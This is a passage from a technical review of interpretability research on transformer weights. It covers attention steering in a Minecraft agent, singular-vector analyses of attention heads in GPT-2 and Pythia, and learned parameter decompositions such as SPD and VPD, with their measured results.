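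Jucys and colleagues knew that image models often rely on irrelevant cues, so they tested VPT by placing a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves, with invisible barriers to keep it still. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. Nothing in the attention plots had suggested this would happen, and the study doesn't identify which heads or weights caused it. An image of an early layer's activations showed no clear boundary between the villager and the leaves, which fits the mistake but doesn't establish its cause. When the agent could attack only above 99% certainty, it stopped hitting the villager but got stuck digging.

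Steering also worked without words. The team recorded the first feed-forward layer's activations in front of a tree and in an empty field, then added three times the difference while the agent played. The agent punched the air where there were no trees. When the team subtracted the difference instead, the agent did not attack a tree in front of it. This is causal evidence that the layer's activations influence attacking, but the steered agent could no longer complete its usual tasks, so the vector affected much more than one behaviour.

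The study covers one trained model and removes only one attention output at a time. It doesn't trace connections between heads or project weights onto the actions. Such a projection would be possible because VPT has a short list of keyboard keys, but there would be the same risk of reading too much into the result as in a gridworld.

### Two studies of decision transformers

*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* makes attention patterns more informative by splitting each action into several tokens. In Deadly Corridor, a scenario of the shooting game ViZDoom, an agent chooses at each time step how to turn, whether to walk forward or back, whether to sidestep, and whether to attack. A standard decision transformer represents each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible combinations with a single token, so a head that attends to that token could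 be using any part of the combination. The new version has a separate token for each of the four choices, so their attention scores can be compared.

Attention maps can be used in the same way as in language models, and the tokens have known meanings, so no substitute for words is needed. But each action token also contains the embedding of the image from that time step, so a high score for the "attack" token may reflect what was on the screen rather than the action. Removing the image embedding from the tokens made the agent play worse, which shows that including it helps performance. The attention scores are only descriptive, and testing whether they reflect the action would require replacing the action in a token while keeping its image.

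The Elastic Decision Transformer, which can vary how much history it uses, has no word vocabulary and outputs continuous movements. *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compares versions of this model trained with different curiosity-like rewards. The paper measures how the embeddings vary together, how long they are and how close they are to perpendicular. Applying the reward to the state embeddings made them more compact, while applying it to the transformer's outputs brought those outputs closer to perpendicular.

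These statistics work on any model because they don't assign a meaning to any direction. The correlation with performance differs between simulated robots, and the study doesn't test whether changing the geometry directly makes a robot move better.

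## 2024 to 2026: do singular vectors mark the directions a model uses?

A singular vector can give a clear list of words or map of a gridworld even if the model doesn't compute with that direction. Since 2024, several groups have tested in running language models whether a few singular vectors explain what an attention head does, and whether changing those vectors changes the output.

Most of the tests use a task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 how GPT-2 small does this. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads steer later heads away from it, and name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0, so head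 8.6 is head 6 of layer 8.

### A few terms per attention score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split individual attention scores into the SVD terms of a head's QK matrix, each of the form sₖ(uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ). A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella hypothesized that if a head responds to particular features in the two tokens, a few terms will supply most of the score. They set aside as noise the largest group of terms with a sum of zero or less, and counted the rest. They did this only where a head placed more than half of its attention on one token. On 256 prompts for the name puzzle, typically 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. The counts were also small on 256 passages of ordinary text.

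The terms that remain fit what each head does. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly uses a single term, and the inhibition head 8.6 uses about the same six terms across prompts. The duplicate-token head 3.0 uses a wide range of terms, as expected, because it has to compare two tokens in every respect.

The small counts are weak evidence by themselves because the counting rule tends to produce them. Suppose the 64 terms were random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that happened to add up to 8, a typical size for such a sum. The four or five largest would usually add up to about 8 too, and the rule would discard the rest as noise. The recurrence of the same terms across prompts is stronger evidence, as is the fact that changing them affects the answer.

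To test for such effects, Franco and Crovella removed or doubled the part of an earlier head's output that lay along a later head's selected directions. For almost all the connections they tested, removing this part made the model worse at choosing the right name. Doubling it generally made the model better. When they edited only the later head's input, the change was tiny, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the residual stream before and after.

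The selected directions also help show which heads communicate. Most earlier heads write at least something that a later head can read, so a plain ranking of contributions to the name movers is mostly noise. Counting only the selected directions makes the inhibition head 8.6 stand out. Franco and Crovella traced connections back from three name movers and kept the most frequent ones. Of the heads in the result, 52% belonged to the circuit known from 2022, and these heads made up 69% of that circuit.

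### Channels between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the same kind of connection using only the weights. They first used a composition score from Elhage and colleagues, which measures how well one matrix's output matches what a later matrix reads. The score is the size of the two matrices' product divided by the product of their sizes, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For whole matrices, the score was uninformative because heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

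The connections became visible when they split the earlier head's OV matrix into its SVD terms. For a term with writing direction u and a later QK matrix M, the score is

‖uᵀM‖ / ‖M‖

The score depends only on the term's direction because its strength cancels out. When paired with name mover head 9.9, one term of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant term each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads through two terms.

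Merullo and colleagues then set individual singular values to zero. They measured inhibition as the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, although editing head 7.3 had little effect. That is a large reduction for one term of one head, since several inhibition heads send the same kind of signal.

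They also replaced a head's entire output with multiples of one writing direction from head 8.10. Moving one way along this direction made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The direction therefore encodes position rather than meaning, which could not have been learned from a list of words. Random heads and other terms had no such effect.

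Interventions like this can mislead, because a new value along a direction may affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore swapped the values along the inhibition directions between closely matched prompts. On average, the swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name, and it switched the answer in 35% of cases. A vector that other researchers had optimised for this purpose achieved 111.5% and 45.1%, so directions taken directly from the weights did almost as well.

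The same channel affects the harder "laundry list" task, in which a prompt lists some objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition terms to values that pointed the name mover to the right position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. They chose the values using the correct answer, so the experiment shows what the channel controls but is not a practical way to improve the model. With nine or ten objects, the regions of the three-dimensional space that stood for different positions began to break up, which may be one reason the model handles long lists badly.

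The method failed for one well-known connection, in which induction heads use their keys to read information from previous-token heads. Merullo and colleagues found no low-dimensional channel there.

### When a feature and a singular vector coincide

Both studies relied on features aligning with singular vectors, without a theory of why they should. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examined this alignment in a toy model whose features could be observed directly. Each token is a sum of feature vectors, which the model learns together with one attention head. The model is trained to recover which features a token contains and to attend to tokens with certain pairs of features.

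With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one relevant pair, the two directions of the head's top term matched the pair. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs, all 40 relevant features matched singular vectors, and the most important pairs had the largest singular values. This is possible only if the relevant features are nearly perpendicular to one another. The model learned to represent them this way, apparently because perpendicular features interfere less when it reconstructs a token. During training, the singular vectors tended to move first and the features followed.

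Part of this can be derived. Suppose the features are fixed and the head should attend only when the attending token contains x₁ and the attended token contains y₁. Let F = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …, summed over all features of attending tokens, and let H be the same sum for attended tokens. The ideal QK matrix is then a multiple of

(F⁻¹x₁)(H⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

This matrix has a single term, which reads along F⁻¹x₁ and H⁻¹y₁. If the features point evenly in all directions, F and H are multiples of the identity matrix, and the reading directions are exactly x₁ and y₁. Franco and colleagues also proved that the reading directions approximately match x₁ and y₁ when the features overlap only a little.

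When the feature vectors overlap more, the direction the head reads along can differ considerably from the feature's own vector. Suppose x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. Then F has the rows (1.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75), and F⁻¹x₁ is (1, −0.58), which is perpendicular to x₂ and 30 degrees away from x₁. The head reads along this direction because that lets it respond to x₁ and ignore x₂. A singular vector may therefore be the direction a head uses to detect a feature without being the vector that represents the feature.

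The alignment also broke down when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because training then included too few examples of each pair. The main experiments gave the head at least as many dimensions as there were relevant pairs. When there were more pairs than dimensions, some features had to share dimensions, though most singular vectors still matched a feature. Nobody knows how many features a typical head in a real language model responds to.

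Features in real models can't be observed directly, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If features align with singular vectors, a few terms should explain why a head attends to one token more than the others. They checked this on the name puzzle, using checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The contributions became concentrated in fewer terms as training went on. This concentration disappeared when the team rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so the sizes of the singular values alone don't produce it. This result also removes much of the doubt about the 2024 counts.

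Some heads showed much less concentration than others. The terms that contributed most to a score often had some of the smallest singular values in the head. Franco and colleagues warn that real features cluster around certain directions, so some singular vectors may match a direction that many features share rather than a single feature.

### Reading QK matrices after all

Millidge and Black's word lists for QK matrices were mostly unreadable. The later work interprets a QK direction by finding which tokens in real text have a large component along it. Franco and Crovella found that, in name mover head 9.9, the size of a token's component in the selected directions cleanly separated names from other words. *Beyond Components* describes one QK term in head 9.6 that gives names and objects an average score of +3.5 and action words such as "went" an average of −4.4. The head's top term responds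 almost only to the first token of the text.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measured how common readable QK directions are. Their method, ACC++, works on one prompt at a time:

1. Choose a head and a token that it attends to strongly.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier parts of the model, and split each output along the head's singular vectors. Each combination of a part and a direction is a candidate signal.
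3. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, including the competition between tokens in the softmax.
4. Remove the most influential signals until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the result.

Repeating these steps for earlier heads gives a circuit for the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the name puzzle averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 for the method's predecessor. In Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used only one singular direction.

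To label a signal, Franco and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens that activated it most in a large text collection and had a language model propose a short description. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to tell these pairs from random ones. It did significantly better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 respectively, compared with 0.76 reported for features from sparse autoencoders.

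Better than chance is an easy standard to meet, and the largest of the three models did worst. The models come from different families, so its size may not be the reason. Even so, the figures contradict the view that QK matrices can't be interpreted. The earlier word lists covered only half of each comparison and relied on an unembedding that has no direct role in attention. Some heads, such as the duplicate-token head with its many terms, will probably still be hard to label by direction.

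The same paper shows how to decompose the QK matrix in models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys, as Gemma and many other recent models do. The effective QK matrix in these models changes with the distance between tokens, and Merullo and colleagues couldn't compute their scores for them. Franco and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, one can move the rotation into the token vectors, which leaves a single matrix per head to decompose.

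### Which directions a task needs

*Beyond Components* applies its learned masks to attention and feed-forward matrices together. It first folds the biases into the weights. The input vector gets an extra entry that is always 1, and the matrix gets an extra row with the bias, so an OV matrix in GPT-2 small has up to 65 terms instead of 64. Every term then gets a mask between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the masks, to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original while making the sum of the masks small. The results for three tasks were:

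| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence from original | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name puzzle | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Name a later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not reported |
| "He" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 0.75 and 0.77 |

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and 0 means they are identical. The low exact match for years is less serious than it appears, because any later year is a correct answer.

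Masking a direction in an OV or feed-forward matrix replaced its value with the one it had for a corrupted version of the prompt, such as one with a different name. The 3 to 9% in the first column are therefore the directions that carry the difference between the two versions of the prompt. The other directions may still be needed to produce a sensible sentence. Masking removed a direction outright only in the QK matrices.

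The masks showed that a direction can be easy to interpret without being useful for the task. The first OV direction of head 11.7 has "herself", "Her" and "hers" among its top words, which suggests a gender direction, and its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other pronoun direction in the paper's selection. Its mask was almost zero because its average activation was 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women. It pushes towards feminine words by nearly the same amount for both, so it can't help the model choose between "he" and "she".

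To test the directions with high masks, the team replaced their activations with the average for the opposite gender. On prompts about men, this changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she". On prompts about women, it changed only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he", although the average lead of "she" over "he" shrank from 2.84 to 1.01 logits. The paper reports perfect reversal, but that was with the directions at five times their normal strength. At double strength, the rates were 100% for "he" predictions and 67% for "she" predictions. The directions clearly influence the pronoun, but at their normal strength they don't account for most of the model's preference for "she".

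*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* focuses on the feed-forward matrices. It treats each term as a detector paired with an effector. The detector responds to a pattern in the input and turns the effector up or down, and the effector carries the meaning of the output. The method estimates how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. In the GPT-2 family, this identified the dominant pathways without the errors that a second, trained network introduces. However, the estimate omits a term's effects through later layers, and a rule such as exclusive-or may still not appear in either matrix's decomposition.

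### Small singular values

It is tempting to save work by interpreting only the terms with the largest singular values. The comparison with random matrices in *Small Singular Values Matter* is evidence against this. In a large random matrix with m rows, n columns (n ≥ m) and entries with standard deviation σ, almost all singular values lie between

σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n))

The input matrix of a feed-forward layer in BERT, an older language model, is 768 by 3,072, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times σ√n. Singular values outside these limits suggest that training has changed the matrix. In one such BERT layer, singular vectors with values above the upper limit or below the lower one had overlaps above 0.5 with the main directions of variation in the activations. The largest overlap for a random direction in 768 dimensions would be about 0.1.

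The study also removed groups of singular values from BERT and Pythia. Removing values from ranges that differed from the random pattern did the most damage. Removing the smallest values could seem harmless before a model was fine-tuned, but it significantly reduced performance afterwards. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether removing them hurts or helps. In Pythia, the directions with the smallest values overlapped with the activations only late in training, so these directions may hold finer details that the model learns last.

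The pattern varies between matrices. The attention-output matrices stayed close to random and showed little overlap with the activations at either end.

This is a reason not to choose singular vectors by the size of their singular values, but it doesn't rule them out as units of explanation. The studies that tested directions causally already choose them in other ways. Franco and Crovella rank terms by their contribution to a particular score, and the learned masks in *Beyond Components* reproduced the original model better than keeping the largest singular values did.

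### Simplified models on new inputs

A small set of directions can reproduce a model's behaviour on familiar inputs but fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They ran SVD on the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, then simplified the second layer by keeping only the top few directions.

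With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the model generalises worse than it does.

A simplified model can also differ from the original by performing better. When Friedman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a rule that puts all attention on the top-scoring token, the model did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than in training. They found similar gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models that predict computer code when they tested them on programming languages not in the training data.

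They decomposed activations instead of weights, but singular vectors of weights carry a similar risk. Someone has to choose which ones to keep, usually with data from one task. The masks in *Beyond Components*, for example, have not been tested on other kinds of prompts. The all-or-nothing attention rule used no data and still failed to match the model on new inputs.

Tracing each prompt separately, as ACC++ does, avoids part of the problem because it recomputes the relevant directions for every input. But it doesn't produce a single simplified model to study. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the name puzzle differed depending on which name came first.

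### Running the tests on a decision transformer

Researchers could run several of these tests on MemoryDT with little or no change. Splitting attention scores into terms requires only the weights and one run of the model. MemoryDT adds its time-step vectors to the tokens instead of rotating queries and keys, so each head has a single QK matrix. The comparison with randomly rotated singular vectors would also work unchanged.

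Composition scores need only the weights, but they would be harder to check in a decision transformer than in GPT-2, where researchers already knew which heads work together. Setting a singular value to zero is equally simple. The difference between the logits for left and right could replace the difference between the logits for two names, as long as one also accounts for the look back.

Learned masks require pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In the Memory task, one can make these pairs by swapping the first object or the order of the targets. The task has only four layouts, however, so the training and test episodes would be almost the same. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest a stricter check, such as learning the masks at a requested return of 0.892 and testing them at 0, or on observations with decoy objects. In a robot model with continuous actions, squared error would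 have to replace the KL divergence.

Automatic labelling would need more adaptation, because the language model would have to describe pairs of game boards instead of pairs of words. The random-matrix limits hold only approximately for matrices as small as MemoryDT's, so a freshly initialised copy of the model would be a better baseline.

Singular vectors would be easier to compare directly with features in MemoryDT than in a language model, because each of MemoryDT's observation tokens is a sum of known vectors. Franco and colleagues could make this comparison only in their toy model, where every token has that form. In MemoryDT, one could check whether any first-layer head reads along the direction that separates a key from a ball at the start. If none does, the formula F⁻¹x₁, adjusted for layer normalisation and for how often objects appear together, gives a second direction to look for.

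## 2025 to 2026: learned decompositions of weights

SVD returns at most as many terms as a matrix's rank, and its directions are always perpendicular. But a network can use overlapping directions to store more features than its space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Since January 2025, a group of researchers, first at Apollo Research and then at the interpretability company Goodfire, has developed methods that learn the terms of a decomposition by training.

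### Three directions in a plane

Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a matrix has one rank-one term for each vector, which reads along the vector and writes along it again. The sum is

M = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = 1.5 I

where I is the identity matrix. Both singular values are 1.5, so every perpendicular pair of directions is a correct SVD, and no pair contains all three vectors. A cleverer algorithm couldn't find them in M either. Five evenly spaced unit vectors with a strength of 0.6 each add up to the same matrix. To tell the two cases apart, one has to know which inputs M receives or what the network does with its output.

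A reader raised this limit with Millidge and Black in 2022 and suggested looking for a larger set of vectors, with only a few needed for any one sample. They agreed that SVD can't recover such a set, but replied that nobody knew how tightly networks pack their features, so SVD might still find a reasonable fraction of the relevant directions. They added that if a network places related features close together, a singular vector might be a useful average of them.

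That works for two vectors 20 degrees apart. The first singular direction of their sum lies halfway between them and has a strength of 1.94, compared with 0.06 for the second. It doesn't work for f₁, f₂ and f₃, whose average is zero.

### Components as large as the network

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, uses both the inputs and the network's output. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and learns several lists of the same length, called parameter components. Training minimises three losses:

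- Faithfulness: the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
- Minimality: the error in the network's output when it runs on only the k most influential components for the current input.
- Simplicity: a penalty on the singular values of the active components, which favours low rank and few layers.

APD estimates a component's influence from gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights would affect the output. The researchers choose k in advance.

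They tested APD on small networks for which they could work out the right answer. One network compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then restores it. With three features and two numbers, its matrix W could have f₁, f₂ and f₃ as columns. The input (1, 0, 0) then becomes f₁, and the network restores it with Wᵀ and a ReLU:

Wᵀf₁ = (1, −0.5, −0.5), and after the ReLU (1, 0, 0)

The natural parts of W are its columns. When only the first feature is present, deleting the other two columns doesn't change the output, because the ReLU sets both values of −0.5 to zero. SVD instead splits W into two terms that each mix several columns.

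Braun and colleagues used five features in two dimensions and 40 in ten. APD's components pointed almost exactly along the columns, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 respectively, but were only 0.893 and 0.935 times as long.

A second network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, even though each function used several neurons. The components matched the functions less cleanly when the neurons were spread over two layers. Deleting half of the components hardly changed the output as long as the relevant component remained, although some components also contained part of a second function.

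APD is impractical for larger models. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on k.

### Rank-one subcomponents and random removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) avoids both problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each matrix as a sum of rank-one terms called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

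As in SVD, each term has a reading direction V and a writing direction U, but the number of terms, C, can exceed the matrix's rank, and the directions need not be perpendicular. For a 256 by 256 matrix, a subcomponent takes 512 numbers, whereas an APD component takes 65,536.

SPD replaces k and the gradients with a causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and each input. A small neural network predicts g from V · x, the input's component along the reading direction. If g is 0, removing any part of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

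m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, and one with g = 0.2 keeps between 20% and 100% of its strength.

The first of the four losses is the faithfulness loss from APD. The second compares the original output with the output of the randomly weakened network, and the third does the same with one layer replaced at a time. The fourth adds up the importances, each raised to a power p, to keep them small.

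SPD weakens subcomponents by random amounts, which makes it possible to detect effects that cancel. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would classify both as unimportant. SPD also removes more of one than the other, which changes the logit, so both have to count as important.

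This also settles some cases where SVD has no unique answer. In the earlier four-dimensional head with two equal singular values, responding to a key takes one term if keys and returns have separate terms, and two if each term mixes the two. The importance penalty therefore favours separate terms.

On the feature-compressing networks, SPD's subcomponents matched the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were within about 1% of the columns' lengths. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix between the compressing and restoring steps. When the network compressed five features into two dimensions, SPD split this matrix into two subcomponents rather than five.

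SPD would therefore probably not recover the three terms of M = 1.5 I either. For the input f₁, the first term writes f₁, and the other two write −0.5f₂ and −0.5f₃, which add up to 0.5f₁. All three terms affect the output, so a two-term description has a lower importance penalty. Whether three overlapping directions count as three parts depends on whether the rest of the network lets one remove them separately.

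### The objection about output matrices

In the network with 100 functions, SPD split the feed-forward input matrix W_in into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the output matrix W_out into 50, most of which were active whichever function the network was computing. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that W_out is a single part of rank 50. They attributed APD's earlier division of W_out into 100 parts to a badly chosen k.

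In a discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), a reader objected that the method had revealed nothing about W_out, the more interesting matrix. The reader argued that the result for W_in was easy to get because 100 vectors in a 1,000-dimensional space can all be linearly independent. The reader also expected SPD to work poorly on every W_out in a transformer, since each has a direct linear path to the logits through the unembedding.

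One of the method's developers replied that SPD should return a single part if the network uses the matrix as one linear map. When many computations share the same neurons, giving each its own subcomponent in W_out would add a lot of noise, so this should rarely happen in networks. The developer agreed that the toy network was a worse test than the team had hoped, because later work found that the network probably doesn't compute in superposition.

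An undivided W_out can be a correct result, for the reason given in the reply, but it can still be uninformative. Whether output matrices in real transformers divide has to be tested, and the later work on language models provides some evidence.

### Extending the method to transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to sequences. The original importance networks process one token at a time, so they might not distinguish the two uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", even though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer to these networks.

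They first decomposed a two-layer attention-only model that reads a sequence containing a special marker twice and has to repeat the token that followed the first marker. SPD found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. It found 11 in the second value matrix, probably because that matrix has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy. SPD needed fewer terms than a truncated SVD to match the model's output.

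The decomposition reproduced the output almost exactly, but it reproduced the first layer's attention pattern less accurately, with a KL divergence of 0.385. The task is also easier than the one ordinary induction heads perform, because the model only has to recognise one marker instead of any repeated word.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and one linking Tiger Woods to golf. Ninety-six subcomponents were active. Suppressing one or two directions in the first feed-forward layer made the correct sport much less likely for one athlete and had little effect on the other.

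With so little data, most of the weights are irrelevant to the examples, and training can use the spare subcomponents to build a circuit that the original model never had. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith added losses that replace only a random subset of the layers at a time, so some parts of such a circuit may be missing.

### A whole language model

In *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), the search for damaging removals is no longer left to chance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the method as similar to SVD, but with terms chosen for their effects on the network's output. VPD has five losses:

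- the output error after random weakening, as in SPD
- the output error after adversarial weakening, in which gradient ascent looks for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant subcomponents
- the penalty on importance
- a penalty on subcomponents that are important for many inputs, which discourages two unrelated mechanisms from sharing one
- a penalty on the remainder, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents

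The team applied VPD to all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at each token position. When the team allowed anywhere from half to four times as many subcomponents, about the same number remained in use.

Each of these matrices has a rank of at most 768, so a full SVD would give up to 18,432 terms. VPD produced fewer terms than that in total, although it may have produced more terms than the rank in some individual matrices. In this model, its main advantage over SVD is probably that it can find different directions, rather than more of them.

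VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all heads in a layer together. In each head, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent contribute

(V_Q · xᵢ)(U_Q · U_K)(V_K · xⱼ)

to the attention score, where U_Q and U_K are the parts of the writing directions that belong to that head. (The model also rotates queries and keys by position, which changes the middle factor.) One such pair made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention. Another pair connects verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it". An SVD of each head's QK matrix would have to describe the same behaviour separately in every head.

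The decomposition also split the output matrices into subcomponents. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent of the last layer's W_out lowered this to 0.158, and removing one in the previous layer lowered it to 0.243. Removing both lowered it to 0.046, and the model then gave other closing marks higher probabilities. This contradicts the reader's prediction that SPD-like methods would find nothing specific in a transformer's output matrices, though it doesn't show how they would treat a network known to compute in superposition.

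Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes editing a weight subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". The team changed the subcomponent's writing direction to the unembedding vector for "o", and the model then predicted shocked faces. The edit needed no training and had about as few side effects as fine-tuning, but didn't perform quite as well.

### How much the selected subcomponents explain

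*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports how well the decomposed model predicts text when different subcomponents are active. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the decomposed model's.

| Active subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
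| Unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The selected subcomponents therefore produce sensible text, but lose much of what the model learned late in training.

Adversarial weakening does more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.84 after 80 and 25.26 after 160. Many subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant can thus change the output when the right combination is weakened. The team argues that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but doesn't claim to have reached the right level.

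One example shows why they test for this. After "The princess lost", the original model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would make the same prediction and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. The probability fell below 0.0005 when gradient ascent could choose the strengths of the other subcomponents, even though the six had looked like a plausible explanation, with two of the four in one pathway carrying information from "princess" to the next position.

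Selecting subcomponents under adversarial weakening gave a set of 150 instead of six, and the probability could still fall to 0.443. The team suspects that many published circuits have the same problem as the set of six. The learned masks over singular directions in *Beyond Components* probably have it too, since they were trained without adversarial search.

VPD's subcomponents are about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with sparse features. The team tested this by asking a language model to pick out the one text that didn't activate a subcomponent. VPD scored competitively once the team ignored importances below 0.1. With each method's standard training, VPD also reproduced the model better for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods used the same training objectives.

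### Making the weights sparse

Researchers can also train a network to have simpler weights from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by forcing most weights to zero. The resulting circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. The paper also trains sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that connect them to an existing dense model.

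In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single feed-forward weights in weight-sparse transformers have a describable purpose. They removed one weight, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places. The weight passed if restoring it only at the places the program identified undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

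In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed the test on ten new texts, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives higher figures, 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which match the results of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's less strict test on a single new text. By either measure, most nonzero weights have no short description.

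Sparse training is also expensive. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, cite a cost of 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model with similar ability. They propose a cheaper alternative that starts from a trained model and approximates each matrix as

W ≈ AB

where most entries of A and B are zero. With activations as rows, column i of A and row i of B form one unit, which reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Singular vectors generally have no zero entries, so a circuit with only a few SVD terms can still have thousands of connections.

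Yan and colleagues fitted A and B to a small sample of activations, and also tested a version that needs no data. At equal accuracy, their method used less than 1% of the data that transcoders and VPD needed, and its circuits had fewer connections. For the circuit comparison, they used a modified version of VPD because training with its original losses didn't reproduce the replaced matrix accurately enough. Their method also worked on a single matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters.

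Sparsity, unlike SVD, depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary. Rotating the stream would make its sparse vectors dense. This is less of a problem for the neurons of a feed-forward layer, whose coordinates are not arbitrary.

### Cost and reliability compared with SVD

SVD needs no data or training and can decompose a small model's matrices in seconds. The result is always the same, apart from the signs of the singular vectors and cases where singular values are nearly tied, and the terms add up exactly to the matrix. SPD and VPD have to run the model many times on suitable data, and they train both the subcomponents and a network that predicts their importance.

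The researchers also have to choose how strongly to penalise importance. In the network with 100 functions, a weak penalty made many subcomponents of W_in respond to the same function, while a strong one pushed importances well below 1 and split W_out into too many parts. SPD's results were consistent across random starting points on the simplest feature-compressing networks, but not always on two- and three-layer networks.

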